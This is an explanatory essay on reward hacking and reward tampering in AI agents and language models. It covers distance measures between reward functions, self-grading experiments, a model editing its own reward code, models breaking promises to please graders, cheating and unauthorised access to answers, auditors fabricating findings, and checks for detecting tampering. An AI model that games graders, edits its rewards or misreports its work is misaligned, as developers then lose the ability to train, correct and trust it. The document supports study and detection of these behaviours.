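Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a pair is unhackable only if the two functions rank every policy the same way or one of them gives all policies the same return. The proof resembles the one about utility functions, and is easiest to follow for policies that can remember a coin toss. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither function gives all policies the same return. Then some policy is best under both functions and some policy is worst under both. Let the agent toss a biased coin at the beginning, and follow the best policy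 with probability p and the worst one otherwise. For any other policy π, some value of p makes this mixture as good as π under the first function, and some value does so under the second. If these values were 0.3 and 0.5, for example, the mixture with p = 0.4 would be better than π under the first function and worse under the second, so the pair would be hackable. For each policy, the two values must therefore be equal, so both functions rank all policies the same way.

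The same result holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic. With a finite set of policies, there are always unhackable pairs of reward functions that are not equivalent, but an agent that learns by gradual adjustment doesn't choose from a short list of policies.

Except in trivial cases, any pair of reward functions with a positive STARC distance between them is hackable. This makes hackability too strict to be a useful test. If we add 1 to the reward for every step of the parcel robot's task, the original and new reward functions are a hackable pair, but the robot still delivers. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. They cite experiments by Pan and co-authors, who built flawed reward functions for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

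*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking less strictly. It considers reward functions that correlate with the true one when an agent follows a base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a function earns less true reward than the base policy. If the parcel robot's base policy is to toss a coin at every choice, its true return is about 5.3. Adding 1.2 to the reward at every step would then lead to hacking, but adding 1 would not. With 1.2 added, the robot would shuttle, which has a true return of 0. This definition is closer to what people mean by the term, but whether a change leads to hacking now depends on the base policy.

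### What a small distance leaves open

A measure can only detect differences in the transitions it covers. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward function they named Mirage. It matches the true one everywhere except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where the reward is higher than at the real goal. Random actions rarely led to this spot and an expert never went there, so the EPIC distance between the two functions was 0.017 with transitions from random actions and almost 0 with the expert's. But an agent trained on Mirage had a return of about −30, as bad as with the worst learned function. When they mixed random and expert behaviour, the distance rose to 0.40. They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but this requires guessing in advance which transitions a trained agent might find.

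A STARC distance may also no longer hold if the environment changes. The two reward functions for the slippery grid described earlier have a STARC distance of 0, but when the floor dries the distance becomes 2, the largest possible. We can recompute it if we know what the new environment is like. EPIC gives the two functions a nonzero distance from the start, but it also counts many differences that will never matter.

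A small distance between reward functions is also less reassuring the harder an agent optimises. With 1.2 added to every step, delivering has a return of 11.28 and shuttling has 12. An agent that settles for a nearly optimal return will probably keep delivering, and its operators will see nothing wrong. A better optimiser switches to shuttling to gain the extra 0.72, and its return under the original rewards drops from 9 to 0. In the experiments that Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe, the true reward also rose with the flawed one for a while and then collapsed.

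### Learned rewards for robots and language models

Researchers now routinely use these distances to assess learned rewards. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reward models based on images and text reduced their EPIC distance from the true rewards in every environment tested. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) describes a reward model trained to minimise the EPIC distance.

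For language models, there is usually no true reward function to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned functions with one another in such cases, arguing that a large cluster of similar ones is more likely to be correct. But a cluster may instead reflect a common origin. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had reward models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and found that models were more alike if they had the same developer, a similar size or the same underlying language model, from which they seem to inherit biases.

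That comparison used Kendall's τ, which depends only on how often two reward models put a pair of answers in the same order. This handles the models' very different scales, but it also discards differences that affect training, such as how much better one answer is than another. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) keeps this information. It divides the gap between the rewards for two answers to a prompt by the standard deviation of all the rewards.

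Without canonicalisation, however, a harmless edit can distort the result. Suppose two prompts each have one answer with reward 0 and one with reward 1. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the rescaled gap between the two answers to each prompt is 2. If we add 10 to both rewards for the second prompt, the standard deviation rises to about 5 and the gap shrinks to 0.2, although the best policy stays the same. STARC's first step, which for single answers amounts to subtracting each prompt's average reward before rescaling, would prevent this.

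EPIC can also measure how much a revision changes a reward function. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots without seeing each task's reference function, then revised them based on how the trained robots behaved. The paper cites EPIC distances as further evidence that later revisions mainly reweighted existing terms and seldom changed the structure.

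A small distance from a reference function is a good sign only if the reference is sound, because a reward function at distance 0 would reward the same bad behavior. Some of the reference functions in these tasks had faults. Of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters, two of the paper's authors, found all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock on the spot earned about as much. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

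## How would meaningful reward tampering show in a trained system?

A distance of 0 between two reward functions means that an edit was harmless, but we can't infer from it who made the edit or whether they had permission. Suppose the parcel robot's operators triple all its rewards, and an identical robot triples its own. Both robots start with the same reward function and end with the same tripled one, but only the second robot has tampered.

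Tampering can also leave the reward function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world in which the agent sees only four squares at a time and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on a certain tile lets it add a fake diamond to its view. It can get the highest possible reward by adding four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, without moving any real ones. The code that counts diamonds stays the same, so the distance between the old and new reward functions is 0.

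This is tampering because the designers relied on the condition that diamonds in the image correspond to diamonds in the world. The condition has to allow some variation, since the image also changes whenever the agent turns round. It also has to be about the diamonds, because a photograph of a diamond held up to the lens would meet a condition that only required the camera to show whatever was in front of it.

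For a language model that learns to write code, the conditions might be that the developers' own grading script runs on the model's real program and that the model hasn't seen the hidden tests. Nobody can work out these conditions from the script alone. Developers who want to recognise tampering should write them down before training starts, or they may argue later about whether a surprising trick was allowed.

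### Three questions about an edit

Even with the conditions written down, "did it tamper?" mixes up three questions that can have different answers:

- Did the agent alter the reward process?
- Does the altered process reward different behaviour?
- Did training on the altered rewards change what the agent does?

The table gives four cases for a code-writing model trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task.

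| What happens | Altered the process? | Rewards different behaviour? | Training changed the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model triples the reward of every attempt in a batch | yes | no | no |
| It makes the grader pass every attempt, and the developers discard the batch | yes | yes | no |
| It makes the grader pass any attempt that contains the edit, and training continues | yes | yes | yes |
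| It passes a weak test without solving the problem, and training continues | no | no | yes |

The last case is a problem with the test, and a better test would fix it. In the second case the model is no worse than before, but the developers have learned that it will change a grader.

A harmless edit can also be evidence of what an agent is pursuing. A realistic agent judges the future by its present reward function, so it usually has no reason to spend time tripling its rewards, while an agent that pursues large reward numbers does. A pointless edit can therefore be better evidence of the agent's goal than a useful one.

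How revealing it is depends on how often other agents do the same thing by accident. Suppose 5% of coding agents are inclined to tamper, and they make a harmless change to the grading file in 20% of their runs. The other agents do so in 2% of runs, perhaps while tidying up a folder. If we see one such change, the chance that the agent is inclined to tamper is

(0.05 × 0.2)/(0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 34%.

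With these made-up figures, the change is a good reason to look at the agent's other runs, but the innocent explanation is still more likely.

### What is different about language models

Unlike the agents in the theorems, a language model usually has no reward function to plan with. The reward code runs outside the model, which normally doesn't see the resulting number while it works, and Turner argued that training need not produce a model that represents reward at all. If the model edits the reward code, the edit affects its behaviour only if developers then train it on the altered rewards.

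The effect of an edit therefore depends on whose rewards it changes. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task. Two are correct and get a reward of 1, and two are wrong and get 0. GRPO gives the correct attempts an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If one of the correct attempts triples the rewards of all four, the advantages stay the same. If it triples only its own reward, the rewards are 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The other correct attempt now gets no credit, and training makes the edit more likely.

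In a trained system, multiplying rewards by a positive number is safe only if every attempt gets the same multiplier, even though this kind of scaling is the safest edit in utility theory.

### Models that grade themselves

The simplest way to give a language model control over its reward is to let it mark its own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure scored each summary by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary.

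| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | external score |
| Honest | yes | external score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

The model grades itself in both the Honest and Selfgrade conditions, and the prompts are the same. If grades rise more in Selfgrade than in Honest, the cause must be the link between grades and reward.

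Africa and Ting first prove that manipulation is the best policy in such a setting, much as it was for a hedonistic agent that could switch to the maximum utility. If a manipulating step always brings the maximum reward of 1, an honest step with an expected reward of at most r loses at least 1 − r. The proof doesn't establish whether training will find this policy, so the experiment is useful.

Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summarising articles rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 for summaries but about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation looks more attractive early in training when a task is ambiguous.

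Only part of that inflation came from the incentive. In the Honest condition, where grades had no effect on reward, inflation on summaries was still about 0.55, though it was near zero or negative on the other two tasks. So more than half of the inflation on summaries may be ordinary overconfidence. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic while keeping an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can inflate its grades without giving up on the task.

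The damage probably came from grades that no longer depended on the answer, rather than from high grades themselves. The training method, REINFORCE, changes the model in proportion to the reward minus a baseline, which here was a running average of earlier rewards. If every grade rose by 0.3, the baseline would soon rise too, and after 20 rounds the increase would add less than 0.04 to the difference. But suppose the baseline is 0.6 and the model writes a poor summary and grades it 0.9. Training then reinforces both the summary and the grade. Once every answer gets a grade of 1, training no longer favours good answers over bad ones. This is an inference from the training method, as Africa and Ting didn't test a uniform rise.

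A smaller experiment fits this explanation. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had Qwen3.5-2B rate each of its answers from 0 to 9 and used the rating as the answer's reward. GRPO cancels any increase shared by all 16 answers to a prompt, and the rating earned a reward only for being a valid number. Raising every rating equally therefore gained nothing, and the outcome depended on which answers the model rated above others. The 60 runs drifted in very different directions. Some models claimed to have feelings, while others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense or wrote in their answers that the answers deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it didn't isolate the causes.

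Here too, whether the self-graders tampered depends on the conditions. Africa and Ting asked the models for grades, so grading was part of the models' task. The models' grading counts as tampering only because the grades were supposed to be honest. The experiment covers only small models and one very simple kind of manipulation, so we can't infer from it how often a larger model would look for a way to change its reward.

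### From flattery to edited rewards

An earlier experiment at Anthropic came closer to that question. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious tricks, from flattering users about their politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model access to code for its own reward, which it had never been able to edit in training.

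The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. A model without the special training never did so in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to use the earlier tricks made the edits rarer but didn't eliminate them. The researchers had designed the tasks so that tricks would earn reward, so the result shows that this kind of generalisation can happen, but not how common it is in ordinary training.

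By 2026 there was evidence from the training of leading models too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, collect some of it from outside tests and from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models:

- Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader might check. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.
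- Inside Claude Fable 5, environments that were easier to cheat in had a different representation from the others, and this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.
- Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task.
- The evaluation group METR recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

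OpenAI describes a model that, when deciding how to report survey results, reasoned about how to "maximize final reward". The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. In another example, a model referred to both an evaluation and a training environment, which makes it hard to tell awareness of being tested from an attempt to game training.

Very little of this is strictly reward tampering. A model that reasons about a grader, or even reads the grading script, hasn't altered anything. Cheating breaks a condition of the test, but the grader may still be working exactly as its developers wrote it. The findings are relevant because a model can hardly alter a grader deliberately without representing it, and these models seem to represent theirs.

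### Does a model do what it thinks the grader rewards?

A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it behaves as it does, because a model can act on an assumption about its grader without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues therefore change that assumption and check whether the model's behaviour changes too. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

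The researchers train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that treat a claim about what its grader rewards as fact. Telling the model the claim directly wouldn't work well, because it might disbelieve the statement or take it for a test. The documents describe only what is rewarded or preferred, never how an AI model responds, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

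Teaching the model about the grader alone turned out to be misleading. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like it too and adopt the style for their sake. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model. One learns that the grader prefers style f and the developers prefer the opposite, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is

(rate of f when the grader prefers it) − (rate of f when the developers prefer it).

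A positive result means the grader's preference has more influence. In the terms of the earlier theorems, the method edits the model's beliefs about the reward function but not the function itself.

The main subjects were four versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which makes changes near 0% or 100% easier to compare with changes in the middle of the range.

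| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern, as did tests of harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Results changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints had learned the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the result. But the increase was clear in some evaluations and doubtful in others.

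In further tests on models with known preferences, the method correctly identified those trained to please a grader or OpenAI's leadership, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. For a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat for reward, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The corresponding figures for Kimi K2.5 were 15 and 2.

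The effect may not appear in every model trained with reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a student project from a training course, tried to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This one project doesn't outweigh the o3 results.

A model that seeks reward doesn't necessarily tamper with it. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in order to satisfy a grader, which it could do without changing the grader. But if a model does whatever it thinks will be rewarded, the designers' wishes provide little protection once it finds a way to change the reward.

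### How such habits spread in training

Training can make a habit more common even if the reward function never mentions it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor w and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Let z be 1 for attempts that show the habit and 0 for the others. The habit's new rate is the average of wz divided by the average of w, so its rate changes by

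covariance of w and z, divided by the average of w.

Suppose a model edits its grader in 1% of attempts and these always count as successes, while its honest attempts succeed half the time. Each update multiplies the probability of every successful attempt by 1.2, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The rate of editing rises from 1% to 1.09% after one update and to about 44% after 50, provided the honest attempts don't improve.

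The simplest experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* used a table of probabilities as the policy and a reward that depended only on the quality of each action. A trait that had no effect on reward still became more common when it tended to accompany good actions, and rarer when it tended to accompany poor ones. A harmless edit to the reward function could spread in the same way, just because better attempts happened to include it. An increase in editing during training therefore doesn't prove that the edits increased the reward.

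A trait can't become more common if no action in the table displays it. This is less reassuring for real language models, because what they learn in one situation affects what they do in others. For example, the model that Denison and colleagues trained had never edited its reward before the test in which it did so.

The variety of training tasks may matter too. Suppose a model gets 10,000 updates spread evenly over its tasks. With 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps in only one of them gets 1,000 relevant updates, but with 1,000 kinds it gets 10. Working out what the grader rewards could help in every task, so it could get 10,000 either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at first. Developers usually add more varied tasks when a model has learned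 a narrow trick, and this could also encourage reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments about why traits spread, most of which are still qualitative.

Some models also reason about how training will change them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers that training could reinforce a bad action it takes now, making that action more likely later. Nobody prompted it to consider this, and the tasks didn't mention training. Højmark and Newman suspect that this behavior developed from reasoning about graders.

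This resembles the realistic agent's reason for protecting its goals, except that the model would influence its training through its actions rather than by editing code. In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A model could use the same reasoning to protect a goal its developers didn't want. Whether that would count as tampering depends on whether the developers assumed the model would behave in training as it does elsewhere.

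### Start with the code and the data

A developer who suspects tampering can check the reward process first and then the model. The easiest check is to compare the grading code, tests and stored rewards with protected copies, then run the original grader on the saved answers to see whether it produces the same rewards. This check is also the most likely to find harmless edits, which later checks are designed to ignore or may miss.

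A check for reward tampering will raise false alarms about authorised repairs and accidental changes, and rules for spotting suspicious code can be too broad. The model card *GLM-5.3* gives two examples from coding benchmarks. A rule meant to catch calls to outside services also flagged solutions that called a model on the local machine, and a rule about imported software could reject valid programs. The developers replaced these rules with a language model that inspected the solutions.

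The check misses tampering that leaves the files alone, such as fake diamonds on a camera lens, a dishonest self-assigned grade, or influence on the people who provide the feedback. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms affect users' emotions to get more likes. If this is true, and the algorithms are supposed to provide useful content, they are already tampering with their reward process, even though their code would look normal.

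### Compare the rewards before and after

If the reward function has changed, we next need to find out whether the change matters. We can score the same answers with the old and new versions, remove harmless differences such as scale and a constant added for each prompt, and measure the difference that remains.

We need to compare the two graders on answers from after the change as well as before it, including some that try to exploit the change. Suppose the altered grader passes any program that contains a certain line. If no earlier program contains that line, the graders agree on every earlier answer, and the distance measured on those answers is 0.

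This check will also miss false inputs, because the function that processes them hasn't changed. It will miss an agent that prevented a correction for the same reason. To catch a prevented correction, we have to compare the running function with the one that should be running, as well as with yesterday's version.

An independent measure of success can reveal false inputs, as accuracy did for the self-graded summaries. But a gap between a model's own grades and its accuracy isn't proof of manipulation. In Africa and Ting's Honest condition, that gap was about 0.55 on summaries, even though the grades didn't affect the reward. A comparison group without the incentive is the best protection against mistaking such a gap for manipulation.

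### Compare the model's behaviour

A change in the reward function may not have affected the model yet. To check whether it has, we can test the model on the same tasks before and after the suspect training. We also need a control model that starts from the same checkpoint and trains for equally long on the intact rewards. Without it, we might blame the tampering for changes that any training would have caused, including traits that happened to accompany success.

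Rare behaviour is easy to miss. At the rate Denison and colleagues found, someone who ran 500 trials would have about an even chance of seeing no edits. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 2,200 trials.

A reward-seeker is also hard to detect because it behaves identically to a model that shares its developers' aims wherever the grader rewards what the developers want. Developers try to choose ordinary training tasks where the grader does this, so more trials on the same tasks won't tell the two models apart.

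### Test the model in new environments

The remaining check uses environments that the model hasn't trained on, where doing the task and getting the reward require different actions. Some should let the model alter a mock reward process in an isolated system. Others can change what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

A change in behaviour can have an innocent cause here too. In the promise test, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, probably because they all drew attention to honesty. Only the difference between the two copies is evidence that the grader's preference had an effect, and a researcher who had used just one set could have mistaken the shared drop for that effect.

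Developers increasingly use AI auditors to run such tests, and the auditors can raise false alarms of their own. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors to find hidden behaviour in other models. When the reward depended on how worrying the findings were, the auditors learned to fabricate alarming ones. A reward based on comparing pairs of investigations worked better, but the auditors also had to train on models with no hidden behaviour. When such models made up half of the training, the score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%.

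A good result is harder to interpret. The model may not have remembered the documents during the task, which Højmark and colleagues found was common in some environments, or it may have recognised the test. It may also seek reward only in settings that resemble its training, so a good result in conversation is weak evidence of how the same model behaves when it writes code.
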